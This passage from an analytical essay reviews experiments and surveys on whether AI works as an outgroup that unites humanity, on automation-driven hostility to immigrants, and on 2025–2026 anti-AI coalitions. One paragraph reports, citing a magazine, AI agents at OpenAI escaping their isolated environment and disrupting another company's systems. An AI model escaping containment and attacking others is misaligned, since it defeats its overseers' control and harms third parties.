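The final study, with 607 participants, did find an overall effect. Compared with those who read a control text, participants who read about robots chose pairs of circles with more overlap between themselves and humanity, and rated human outgroups 5.2 points higher out of 100. The results were similar for White participants and for the many Black and Hispanic Americans in the sample. However, the robot text said that robots might soon be marrying people and running for office, and then asked readers to consider "how you might feel about other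 humans" if robots became more common, which comes close to telling them what the study is about. The control text said that people differ in whom they want as leaders and doctors, which may have drawn attention to human differences.

Across all six studies, Jackson and colleagues estimate a small average effect of *d* = 0.26. The clearest reductions in prejudice came from the questionnaire with a robot son-in-law and the text about robots running for office. These two results are also the easiest to explain in other ways. Most of the other significant effects on prejudice were close to the significance threshold. I would treat the studies as early evidence that needs repeating, preferably outside the United States and with a delay before the questions.

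In VICE's *Having Robot Co-Workers Will Make Us Less Racist, Researchers Think*, the sociologist Enakshi Dua objected that racism depends heavily on implicit biases, which such surveys don't address, and that online studies leave out people without access to technology. Castelo agreed that robots "certainly aren't going to get rid of racism altogether." The *American Psychologist* article is also more cautious than its title, and includes data from 37 nations linking faster automation to growing prejudice. The researchers suggest that robots reduce prejudice when people picture them as a kind of being, like a humanoid in a factory, but not when they picture a self-checkout till.

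### Using AI and understanding it

Most people now encounter AI as text or a voice, not as a humanoid, so it matters whether ordinary software can also serve as an outgroup. *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* reports surveys that began in China in June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. The surveys measured exposure to AI and experience with it separately. Exposure was how often people used products that require little understanding, and experience was use that teaches a person something about how AI works. Among 806 people, identification with humanity correlated with experience (0.30) but not reliably with exposure.

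They explain this with an example from American college football. Berkeley fans compare their football team with Stanford's football team but not with Stanford's baseball team, because a rival has to be similar and close enough for a comparison. On this view, a person who uses a voice assistant to set a timer has no more reason to compare herself with the assistant than with an oven. The surveys fit this explanation, since people who thought AI was more humanlike and closer to human ability also identified more with humanity.

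In a further survey of 981 people, experience still predicted identification with humanity after the researchers accounted for education, travel abroad and the belief that AI would replace almost all jobs. That belief predicted stronger identification about as well as experience did, while exposure predicted slightly weaker identification. If these patterns hold for today's systems, AI will not unite people just by becoming common.

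These findings call for caution because the researchers did not change anyone's experience with AI. Curiosity may lead people both to learn about AI and to take an interest in the rest of the world. The researchers also calculated most scores by subtracting how strongly participants identified with the Chinese from how strongly they identified with all humans, so a high score could mean a weak attachment to China.

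A final survey did not use the subtraction and found correlations of 0.36 among 90 Chinese participants and 0.71 among 87 Americans. A correlation of 0.71 is remarkably high for two such different things. In this survey, exposure to AI was also associated with stronger identification with humanity, the opposite of the result for the 981 people in China. Without the subtraction, people who choose high numbers on every question will appear both experienced with AI and strongly identified with humanity, which could account for some of both results.

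### Moving the line

A contrast group affects how people see their own group as well as how much they like it. In research published in 2023, the psychologists Santoro and Monin studied how AI changes people's idea of what is essentially human. They distinguished attributes people think AI shares, such as using logic or language, from those people think only humans have, such as personality, morality and relationships. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human.

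People therefore do seem to define themselves against AI, as the mild reading of premise 2 would suggest. But the definition changes as the technology does. Someone who would once have said that language distinguishes humans from machines has to choose something else when machines can talk, and may have to choose again later. In *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, the developmental psychologist pilyoung describes research in which people who had encountered ChatGPT came to question whether even the capacity to feel was unique to humans.

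The attributes people retreat to could also cause trouble among humans. Nearly everyone can use language, and no nation thinks its neighbours can't, but people disagree about what morality requires and tend to take their own group as the standard. If being human comes to mean having good morals and warm relationships, foreigners with different customs may start to look like poor examples of a human being. This is the ingroup projection that Mummendey and Wenzel described among teachers. Nobody in Santoro and Monin's main test rated foreigners, so whether this projection happens with AI is an open question.

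### Robots on one's own team

In the bonus game, people sorted the workers less by race even though the robots belonged to the same community as the humans. In a competition, people may sort by team instead. *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams* reports experiments in which researchers assigned people arbitrarily to teams, some of which included robots, and had the teams compete in a reaction-time game. People felt more empathy for teammates and took more pleasure in opponents' misfortunes. This bias was about equally strong whether the other player was a robot or a human. However, people took extra pleasure in a misfortune that was the opponent's own fault only when the opponent was human.

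*Our Robots, Our Team* describes earlier studies that found less equal treatment. People favoured human teammates over human opponents and robot teammates over robot opponents, but team membership made a bigger difference for humans.

AI may not work as an outgroup for all humans, because AI systems belong to companies and governments, and people may come to see their own country's systems as teammates. A soldier whose life depends on a friendly drone has little reason to feel closer to enemy soldiers just because they are also human.

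### Machines that seem to have feelings

AI can also weaken the contrast by seeming too human. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) argue that when a machine seems to have emotions, people see it as more human and see humans as more like machines, so they treat other humans worse. Kim and McGill tested this in five experiments.

In the first study, 195 people watched a video of the same humanoid robot, Atlas, either dancing or running an obstacle course. They then rated their support for replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms and making them wear tracking wristbands. Most people disliked these ideas, but those who had seen the robot dance disliked them less, averaging 3.04 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.64 for those who had watched the obstacle course.

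Two other experiments measured real choices, though with very little at stake. In one, 280 people read about harsh working conditions at Amazon's warehouses, then chose whether they would want a $25 gift card from Amazon or from the retailer Costco if they won a lottery. Of those who had earlier read that AI could understand and even "feel" emotions, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% of those who had read that it couldn't. In the other, 331 people could donate a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of customer service staff. About 37% donated after reading about a virtual assistant that responded to customers' emotional needs, compared with about 50% after reading about one that summarised customers' information.

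The gift card experiment has the same flaw as Jackson's news articles, because it had no neutral version. The article about AI's limits, which said that machines lack the empathy "crucial in deeply understanding" people, may have made participants kinder by praising humans, and the other article may have had no effect. Another experiment, with 651 people, did include a fairly neutral comparison. People who had read about an AI therapist that responded to subtle emotions rated humans as slightly more mechanical and shallow than did people who had read about a program that summarised survey answers (3.12 against 2.86 on a seven-point scale). Reading about a highly intelligent medical diagnosis program with no apparent feelings made no significant difference.

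Kim and McGill also reversed the effect by telling some participants that Atlas had infrared, ultraviolet, X-ray and thermal vision. With an ordinary description, the dancing robot led to more dehumanization of people than the robot on the obstacle course (3.32 against 2.99 on the dehumanization scale). With the extra vision, it led to less (2.83 against 3.16). Their explanation is that a robot with powers no human has is clearly another kind of thing, so people contrast themselves with it instead of grouping themselves with it.

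This helps to explain why Jackson and colleagues found such a different result. Their robots, including a humanoid applying to be a military commander, were obviously machines. This explanation fits less well with the Chinese surveys, in which people who saw AI as more humanlike identified more with humanity. Perhaps AI must be similar enough to humans for people to compare the two but different enough for people to still see them as separate, although nobody has shown where that range begins or ends. Kim and McGill themselves suggest that machines with very lifelike bodies might threaten people's sense of being human and make them value other humans more.

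The two sets of experiments also measured different things. Jackson and colleagues mainly studied whether people treat outsiders as well as insiders, while Kim and McGill mainly studied how well people treat humans in general. Suppose someone's concern is 8 out of 10 for a compatriot and 6 for a foreigner. A robot could remove her favouritism by raising her concern for the foreigner to 8, or by lowering her concern for both to 5. Only the first change would leave her more willing to make sacrifices for people abroad.

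### Suspicion of people who use AI

Even if people agree that machines are outsiders, they may not agree about the humans who rely on them. Dang and Liu (2024), in *Extended artificial intelligence aversion*, found that people see those who use AI as less human. The online supplement to their article, *Extended AI Aversion*, describes three additional experiments, each with between 250 and 300 participants who read about someone seeking advice:

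| What the person needed | Source of advice | Humanness after using AI | Humanness after asking a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| An idea for a wedding gift | ChatGPT or an expert on weddings | 5.39 | 6.03 |
| Reading for an essay on art history | ChatGPT or a professor | 5.32 | 5.75 |
| A medical diagnosis | An algorithm or a doctor | 5.56 | 5.72 |

The ratings are on a seven-point scale. Participants were also less willing to help the student who had asked ChatGPT to turn the essay into a publication, but they were equally willing to help the patient whichever kind of diagnosis he had received.

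"Less human" is a strong term for what the researchers measured. They asked participants how friendly, sociable, rational and mature the person was, and lowered the person's humanness score for jealousy, impatience and rudeness. These are common human traits, so a low score may partly mean that participants disliked the person. The student who wrote to a professor had also gone to more trouble than the one who typed a question into a chatbot.

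Still, the pattern resembles Morozov's warning that the role of outsider tends to become attached to particular people. If AI is the outsider, a person who spends all day with it can look like someone who has sided with it. This prejudice against AI users may fade as AI becomes ordinary, because it depended partly on participants seeing the AI user as unlike themselves, and it was weaker among those with a favourable view of AI. It could also persist between countries if one adopts AI in schools and hospitals much sooner than another.

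For some people, AI is already more of a friend than an outsider. Developers have designed chatbots such as Replika to respond to users' emotional needs, and Kim and McGill cite evidence that people may open up to an AI therapist at least as much as to a human psychologist. Someone who confides in a chatbot every evening is unlikely to see AI as an outgroup that unites them with strangers abroad.

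### Whether AI is owed anything

People who become attached to AI may also come to think it deserves moral concern. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 2,702 participants, describing an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Describing it as sentient increased moral concern for AI more than describing it as autonomous did, but the autonomous description made AI seem more threatening than the sentient one did.

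An AI that governs itself but feels nothing would therefore be the most convenient outsider for humanity, but people are unlikely to agree that AI fits this description. Pauketat and colleagues cite research in which most experts thought sentient AI was possible, while many members of the public believed it already existed or would exist before 2030.

Companies also disagree. In 2025, Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations. The company has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer, and he regards concern for their welfare as premature and dangerous.

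This disagreement leads to a moral objection to uniting people by contrast with AI. If an AI system can suffer, it has some claim on people's concern, and nobody can yet rule out that some system does suffer or will one day. People who were united by treating AI as an outsider would have a motive to reject that claim, whatever the evidence. The peoples in Sumner's examples who kept the word "people" for themselves had a similar motive, since it is easier to plunder neighbours if you regard them as not quite human.

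One reply is that people can contrast themselves with a group without making it suffer. Brewer found that people can prefer their own group without hating others, and people who contrast themselves with animals still pass laws against cruelty to them. But they also raise and kill billions of animals, and often defend this by pointing to how animals differ from humans. This suggests that people can have moral concern for a group they contrast themselves with, but that the contrast can limit that concern.

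Suleyman's position offers a more direct answer, which is that excluding AI systems wrongs nobody if they feel nothing. This answer is only as strong as the evidence that they feel nothing. A defender could add that humans might lose control of the technology if they included AI systems. That would matter even if the systems did feel something, since people can owe a being decent treatment without owing it power over them. For example, a country may protect foreign visitors from cruelty without letting them vote.

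The objection also has a practical side. Humans who disagree about what AI is owed could turn on each other, as they do over aliens in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, where the Adventist faction welcomes the invaders. An agreement on AI doesn't have to take a side on what AI is owed. Someone who believes that AI systems may suffer has a reason to support a limit on training them, because fewer would then exist to suffer. She could sign a treaty with that limit alongside someone who regards every AI as a dangerous appliance, but she would probably refuse to join a movement founded on the idea that AI doesn't matter.

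## Job threats from AI and the blaming of other people

People who fear losing their work to machines may become hostile to other people instead of the machines. This prediction follows from Sherif's view that real competition makes groups hostile, since automation can make jobs scarce. If people do react to AI this way, fear of it would deepen the divisions that a worldwide agreement has to overcome.

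### Worry about automation and hostility to immigrants

Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2020), in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, reported twelve studies with 31,581 participants. Seven used existing American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017. In these, people who thought automation was worse for workers also had more negative attitudes to immigrants. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for political ideology and for worries about other threats to jobs, such as inflation and companies moving abroad, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*

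That adjustment matters because some people worry about everything, which would make any two worries correlate. Jackson and colleagues found the opposite link in the first of their robot studies, but they used a correction that pushes correlations downwards. Adjusting for other job worries seems a better solution, so I trust the positive link more. That link still doesn't show that worry about automation causes hostility to immigrants.

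Four more studies, some of them experiments, linked concern about automation to support for restricting immigration. Perceived threats seemed to explain the link, both "realistic" (immigrants compete for jobs and benefits) and "symbolic" (immigrants change the country's values and identity). Automation may add to the symbolic threat by making hard work and self-reliance count for less.

The last study came closest to measuring discrimination. Participants imagined a company that had to cut costs, either by restructuring some departments or by adopting technology that would do many of its workers' tasks. They then decided what percentage of each kind of worker to lay off. Those who read about automation chose to lay off a larger percentage of immigrants.

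These participants knew that machines were the reason for the layoffs, and immigrants still fared worse. But participants may have assumed that immigrants do more of the routine work that machines can take over. If so, they were guessing which jobs would disappear, not necessarily taking out their fear on immigrants. A version of the study that stated each worker's tasks would distinguish between these two explanations.

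### A threat to humanity and willingness to help

In *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies*, Xu, Zhang and Yu (2024) asked whether a threat from robots makes people more or less willing to help one another, a question closer to the objection. Acta Psychologica Sinica published the eight studies in 2025 as *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies*.

Two of the studies used large European surveys. The first, with 27,901 people, compared fear of robots with how much people give and volunteer. But the figures for giving were national averages, so it effectively compared 28 countries, and richer countries give much more. The second is better because it used individual answers from 26,751 people and compared people within the same country. Those who saw robots as more of a threat were slightly less supportive of European aid to people in crises elsewhere (a correlation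 of −0.15 before adjustments). A third study, a survey of 148 people, also linked fear of robots to less willingness to help.

The other five studies were experiments in China. All but the letter-writing one used seven-point scales:

| What participants saw or wrote | What the researchers measured | More threat | Less threat | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A video of capable or clumsy robots | Wish to help others | 5.20 | 5.44 | 0.023 |
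| An essay on threats from robots or on robots assisting people | Likelihood of helping in eight situations | 4.86 | 5.11 | 0.023 |
| An article saying robots would replace workers or were a fad | Wish to help others | 5.60 | 5.79 | 0.029 |
| The same articles | Wish to help a particular outsider | 3.76 | 4.26 | 0.007 |
| The same articles | Wish to help a particular insider | about 5.8 | about 5.8 | 0.90 |
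| The same essays as above | Length of a letter encouraging poor children | 72 | 121 | 0.043 |

The fourth and fifth rows come from one experiment with 400 people, who each wrote down the initials of someone from a group they belonged to or from one they didn't. The threat made people less willing to help an outsider but didn't change their willingness to help an insider. Many of those who named an insider had probably chosen a close friend, whom they would have helped anyway.

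The researchers also measured anxiety about humanity's future with statements such as "I am worried about the future of humanity". The threat increased this anxiety, and more anxious people were less willing to help. People's anxiety about their own jobs no longer predicted willingness to help once the researchers accounted for anxiety about humanity. So people who saw a danger to all humans did not respond by treating other humans as "us". Xu and colleagues suggest that people can't confront robots as they would a hostile group, because they don't see robots as having full minds, so they look for an outgroup among humans instead.

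This is the best evidence so far that AI can't take the place of a human enemy. It doesn't support the claim that a group needs an enemy, because the threat did not make people more helpful to insiders. Participants became less willing to help outsiders, but the experiments did not test whether they blamed outsiders or wanted to harm them.

The effects are small, about *d* = 0.28 in most of the experiments. (The preprint gives a much larger figure for the letters, but this looks like a misprint, since the other statistics imply that the threat explained about 2.5% of the variation in their length.) Most of the p-values are also fairly close to 0.05, which was a reason for caution about Jackson's robot studies too. If the true effect is 0.28, an experiment with 270 people would find a significant difference about 63% of the time, so a nearly unbroken run of successes is somewhat lucky.

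Writing the essays may also have made the comparison group more helpful by getting them to think about help. They wrote about robots assisting humans, with education as one example, and some then wrote to children who lacked education. The experiments had no neutral condition, so nobody can tell how much of each difference came from fear and how much from reassurance or thinking about help.

Xu and colleagues adapted their news articles from Jackson's second study, in which reading that robots were here to stay made Americans slightly less prejudiced. Nearly the same headlines had opposite effects in the United States and China. Jackson's participants said how they felt about groups such as immigrants, while Xu's said how much they wanted to help others. The Chinese articles also stated more directly that robots threatened humans. Either difference could help explain the opposite effects,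 or one of the results could be due to chance.

### Why foreigners get the blame

Wu (2021), in *Misattributed blame?*, argues that workers threatened by technology tend to blame immigrants and foreign workers. In a national survey from the 2016 American election, people described their jobs in their own words. Wu matched 2,652 of these descriptions to official occupations, and each occupation to an estimate of how easily computers could take it over, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

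Workers in more automatable jobs were more likely to want less immigration and to oppose free trade agreements, even after she accounted for education, income, party, nationalism and bias towards their own ethnic group. Her estimates imply that if 40% of people in the least automatable jobs wanted less immigration, about 51% of otherwise similar people in the most automatable jobs would. If 40% of people in the least automatable jobs opposed free trade agreements, about 48% of similar people in the most automatable jobs would.

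To rule out the possibility that these workers opposed trade because foreigners really did threaten their jobs, Wu looked separately at people in sectors that don't compete with imports. Even there, people in automatable jobs were more opposed to trade agreements than others were. This is fairly good evidence of misplaced blame, but people can also oppose trade because it has hurt their town or relatives.

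Past automation had a different effect. People who still worked in heavily automated occupations were no more hostile to immigration than others, and were friendlier to trade. Among people who may have lost such jobs, past automation was associated with more opposition to both. So hostility may come from losing work to automation rather than from working alongside it.

People rarely blame technology itself. Of 3,650 answers to an open question about the country's most important problem, only three mentioned automation or technology. Wu points out that people like the convenience of machines and tend to think their own jobs are safe. In a 2016 poll, two-thirds of Americans expected machines to do much of today's human work within fifty years, but four-fifths thought their own job would still exist. Blaming an outgroup may also help people feel more in control. *As robots threaten our jobs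 and identity people seek comfort* (Dolan, 2026) describes research that supports part of this idea. Seeing very capable robots lowered people's sense of control and made them want a clearer social hierarchy.

Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) offer a reason that doesn't depend on people being mistaken. Economic nationalists in rich countries have mixed feelings about machines developed at home, which destroy factory jobs but make the country more self-sufficient. They have no such mixed feelings about foreign imports. The same reasoning could apply to AI, since a worker who loses her job to her own country's AI may still be glad that the country leads in it.

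The pattern also appears outside the United States. In *Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks*, Buzzelli (2023) found that people in six advanced economies who lose from automation tend to blame migrants for their material worries. He thinks the reason is a loss of status.

### Telling people about the machines

People may keep blaming foreigners for threats to their jobs even after learning about the threat from automation. In three experiments reported in "No Rage Against the Machines", the political scientist Baobao Zhang told some participants about that threat, including evidence that it was greater than the threat from immigration or trade. They took in the information but remained as opposed to immigration and trade as before, and were no more in favour of retraining programmes. In Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear*, Zhang suggested that people might be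 reacting to outgroups as such, and not mainly to economic anxiety.

This result counts against the hope that people will stop blaming foreigners once they know about automation. It also counts against the fear that more talk of automation will make people more hostile, because the participants' views did not get worse.

Zhang's participants read about a risk, and people may react differently to actual layoffs. In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, Ladreit (2022) had 2,977 Americans read about a food manufacturer that was dismissing a fifth of its workers. Some read that machines would replace the workers, while others got no explanation. On average, the explanation did not change which policies people supported. Those who read it worried more about American jobs, but not about their own, and most did not find automation especially unfair.

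The explanation did make a difference to people who said they had lost a job to robots or foreign competition. They were more likely than others to support tariffs and limits on immigration when the article gave no reason for the layoffs, but not when it said machines were the cause. This is the most direct evidence that people blame foreigners for job losses when the cause is hidden, although it comes from one subgroup in one experiment.

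Some people do want to restrict the technology itself. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2021), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, found little general support for slowing the adoption of technology at work, but more among people who were worried about it. In *Let Man Have Dominion*, a large survey experiment, a threat to people's status from automation increased support for restricting both technology and immigration. Others look for protection instead of someone to blame. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, found that Americans who feared losing their jobs to robots or AI were more likely to want to join a union, retrain or support higher taxes.

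### Prejudice in thirty-seven countries

Jackson and colleagues' data from 37 nations count against their own conclusion. The countries that automated fastest over the previous 42 years also became more openly prejudiced against outgroups, and rising unemployment explained part of the link.

This need not contradict the experiments by Jackson and colleagues, because automation can have two opposite effects on attitudes towards foreigners. Suppose that talk of robots makes everyone in a country 2 points warmer towards foreigners on a 100-point scale, while one person in ten loses a job and becomes 30 points colder. The average then falls by 1 point, even though the talk of robots had the effect they describe. An experiment in which people read about robots would measure the 2-point rise but not the 30-point drop, because the participants don't lose their jobs.

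The national data may also be misleading. Thirty-seven countries is a small sample, and countries that automated quickly may have changed in other ways over four decades, for instance by taking in more immigrants. The link with unemployment fits Wu's results for displaced workers, but it can't show that automation caused the unemployment or the prejudice.

### Generative AI

Most of this research concerns robots, and some of its assumptions are out of date. The estimates Wu used treated creative work as hard to automate, but generative AI now writes, draws and programs. People may also be more aware now that technology causes job losses. The Harvard Youth Poll of November 2025 surveyed 2,040 Americans aged 18 to 29 and found that they saw AI as a bigger threat to their jobs than immigration or outsourcing (Allwork.Space, *Gen Z Sees AI As A Bigger Job Threat Than Immigration*, 2025). Hartley,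 Jolevski and colleagues found that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years (*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, 2026).

Warnings about AI still seem to change few minds. Menon and Zhang told 2,440 American adults that experts expected transformative AI on dates from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but hardly affected their support for retraining or a universal basic income.

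The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* (2026) found in experiments in the United States and Britain that people who read that AI replaces jobs had less trust in democratic institutions. Lower trust could be a serious problem for an AI agreement even if nobody blames foreigners, because governments have to sign it and persuade their citizens to accept its drawbacks.

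Voting provides some evidence too. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* found, in data from 26 countries, that Europeans in occupations more exposed to AI were more likely to support radical right parties. Other work on Western Europe suggests the opposite, at least for populist right parties, so it is too early to say that AI has the same political effects as earlier automation. People also vote for these parties for many reasons besides immigration.

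### Four explanations

There are at least four explanations for why machines sometimes seem to bring people together and sometimes to divide them. Jackson and colleagues proposed the first two, and Xu and colleagues the others:

| Explanation | People turn on each other when | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group or economic force | They see AI as a tool, not as a kind of being | Treasurers in Jackson's bonus game treated races more equally when robots were also workers | Xu's lifelike robots made people less willing to help |
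| Known or hidden cause | They don't know that machines are taking the jobs | Naming the cause mattered to Ladreit's displaced workers | Zhang's participants knew and did not change their views |
| Scarce resources | They must compete for what is left | Unemployment partly explains the national data | Job worries did not explain the effect in Xu's essay experiment |
| Unequal exposure | Some groups lose much more than others | Hostility in Wu's survey was greater among workers at higher risk | Other differences between those workers could explain it |

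Scarcity seems to me the most promising explanation. It fits the layoff study, in which keeping one worker meant dismissing another, and the research on common threats, in which people cooperated less when they thought resources were scarce. It explains Xu's letters less well, since an encouraging letter to a child takes only the writer's time. Unequal exposure is plausible, but none of these experiments varied it.

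The explanations are hard to separate because they usually occur together. A factory worker who loses her job to an unseen program faces a tool, a hidden cause, a shortage of jobs and an unequal loss all at once. An experiment could separate them by having everyone read about a company that installs an AI system and then dismisses 200 people, with four details varying at random:

- The AI is a named assistant that talks to the staff, or it is a software upgrade.
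- The article says that the AI replaced the workers, or gives no reason for the dismissals.
- Every dismissed worker gets an equally good job elsewhere, or they all compete for a few openings.
- The losses fall equally on immigrants and the native-born, or mostly on the native-born.

This makes sixteen versions, and another group would read about a company with no AI and no dismissals. Each native-born participant would then receive $10 and decide how much to give to an immigrant and how much to a native-born stranger. Unlike Jackson's bonus game, this would show whether a change made participants more generous overall or only made them divide their gifts more evenly, because they would be giving their own money.

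If scarcity matters, guaranteeing new jobs should increase gifts to immigrants whatever the article says about the AI. If the hidden cause matters, naming the AI should increase gifts even when jobs remain scarce. More than one explanation could be right, and the experiment would show which has the largest effect. About 1,050 people across the sixteen versions would give a 90% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.2 for any one of the four details. Having the same chance of detecting whether one detail changes another's effect by 0.2 would take about 4,200 people.

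Even this experiment would study people who had only read about losing a job. A better test of scarcity would follow workers whom AI had replaced, use a lottery to choose which of them received their old wages for a year, and then compare how the two groups treated immigrants.

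## Who is cast as the opponent in AI politics

Since 2025, several campaigns to restrict AI have united people who agree on little else. Campaigners choose their own words, whereas participants in the experiments on robots and jobs read what researchers chose for them. If AI works as an outgroup for humanity anywhere, it should do so in these campaigns. But campaigners can also unite people against the companies that build AI, or against a rival country that might build it first.

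### The superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports developing it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also listed Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among the signatories. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, adds Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, two evangelical leaders and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety put the number of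 signatories at more than 50,000.

The sentence they signed mentions no human opponent or hostile machine. It presents superintelligence only as something nobody should build yet, a common threat rather than a common enemy. In comments the institute published alongside the sentence, some signatories also avoided naming an opponent. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official, called human-level AI "a common challenge for all of humanity". Others singled out companies. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, criticised "the path AI corporations are taking", and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt blamed big tech companies that want to "make zillions of dollars serving ads".

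The 50,000 signatures are some evidence that people with very different politics can accept a rule without first agreeing on whom to blame. They are not evidence of cohesion, because signing a statement takes almost no effort.

The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted 5 from 100, which would count undecided respondents as opponents of the race.

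### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute's next text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), was much longer, with 33 principles. Unions, religious groups, conservative media figures and progressive organisations met in New Orleans in January 2026 to ratify it. Bannon and Rice endorsed it, as did the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the American Federation of Teachers, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026).

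In the preamble, the opponents are human. Companies are running a "race to replace" people, which concentrates power in "unaccountable institutions and their machines". The machines belong to the institutions and do not act for themselves. The preamble also mentions an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. The document ends with a link to "The Merge", a blog post by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, presumably as an example of this view.

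At least eight of the 33 principles make demands on companies, developers or executives. One calls for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. About fifteen others have AI systems, or what they produce, as their grammatical subject, such as the principles that AI must not curtail freedom of speech or cause addiction. But developers would have to meet these demands too. The principle that comes closest to treating AI as an adversary rules out systems that can improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.

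The people who launched the Declaration were blunter. Aguirre said that AI companies were concentrating power "within a handful of billionaires and their machines". Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies accused both Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a related alliance of more than fifty organisations, introduces itself with the slogan "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition." and says its opponent is "a handful of corporations".

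An incident in the summer of 2026 gave campaigners a much better opportunity to blame the machines. According to *Battle over AI Creates New Political Allies and Enemies* (2026), in the socialist magazine International Viewpoint, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environment, described themselves as "a collective" and disrupted the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This is about as close as real events have come to the invaders in Reagan's speeches. Yet when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and set off a wider controversy, he directed his anger at the people building the systems. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" and warned that the systems would soon be superhuman.

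The outgroup in these campaigns is mostly the people who own and build AI. This weakens the hope that AI will unite humanity by being alien to everyone. It also gives the objection some support, because people trying to build a very broad coalition apparently wanted human opponents. But they may have named companies simply because companies would have to obey the rules. A food safety law also regulates food companies without treating them as the public's enemies.

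Some of the supposed opponents also want to be on the human side, and because they are human, they can join it in a way that invaders from Mars could not. Altman has said that OpenAI is "unapologetically on Team Humanity". International Viewpoint counts him, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk among those who want to slow or regulate AI, and puts Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, on the other side. About 1,300 researchers and employees at AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. The billionaires are not united either, since Richard Branson endorsed the Declaration.

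Opposition to AI companies could in principle unite people across borders, because a worker in Brazil and a worker in Japan may dislike the same firm. It could also turn into opposition to the countries where the leading firms are based. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, for instance, has a programme for cooperation among "middle powers", meaning countries other than the United States and China. This could help bring those two countries into an agreement, or it could become an alliance that excludes them.

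People may come to blame the machines more as they deal with them directly. *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), a conference programme from the European Association of Social Psychology, summarises three experiments by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht on why people punish AI. When participants thought about wrongdoing by AI in the abstract, their first intuition was to punish its creators. When an AI had wronged them in a game, they chose to take tokens away from it, even though they knew it would never find out. The campaigners' choice of opponent may therefore reflect a time when most people had only read about dangerous AI.

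### What each side wants

On 15 September 2026, Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders appeared at the same event in Washington, the Pro-Human Assembly, which the institute had organised. "Regulating AI is not a progressive issue. It is not a conservative issue," Sanders said, as Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reports. Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". The speakers agreed that AI needed stronger safeguards, but they had different dangers and remedies in mind. These are the views of four of them, as reported by Curi, by Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, and by Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*:

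| Speaker | Main concerns | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | The loss of tens of millions of jobs | A treaty with China to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |
| Steve Bannon | The power of tech "oligarchs", and China | Executive action by Trump, and no American chips for China |
| Randi Weingarten, president of a teachers' union | Safety and students' data | Politicians who treat safety as being as important as innovation |
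| Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot | Harm to children | A law to protect children from both social media and AI |

Most of these remedies are compatible. Congress could protect children and students' data whatever it thought of China. But Sanders and Bannon disagree about whether to work with China, the question that matters most for a worldwide agreement. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Bannon wants to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem" of AI from the Chinese Communist Party before regulating AI at home. Both treat the tech industry as an opponent, but Bannon also opposes the Chinese government, which Sanders wants as a partner.

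The Declaration could accommodate both men because it contains no principle about China or a treaty, and its signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles it does contain. Project Liberty, one of the endorsing organisations, said the provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy.

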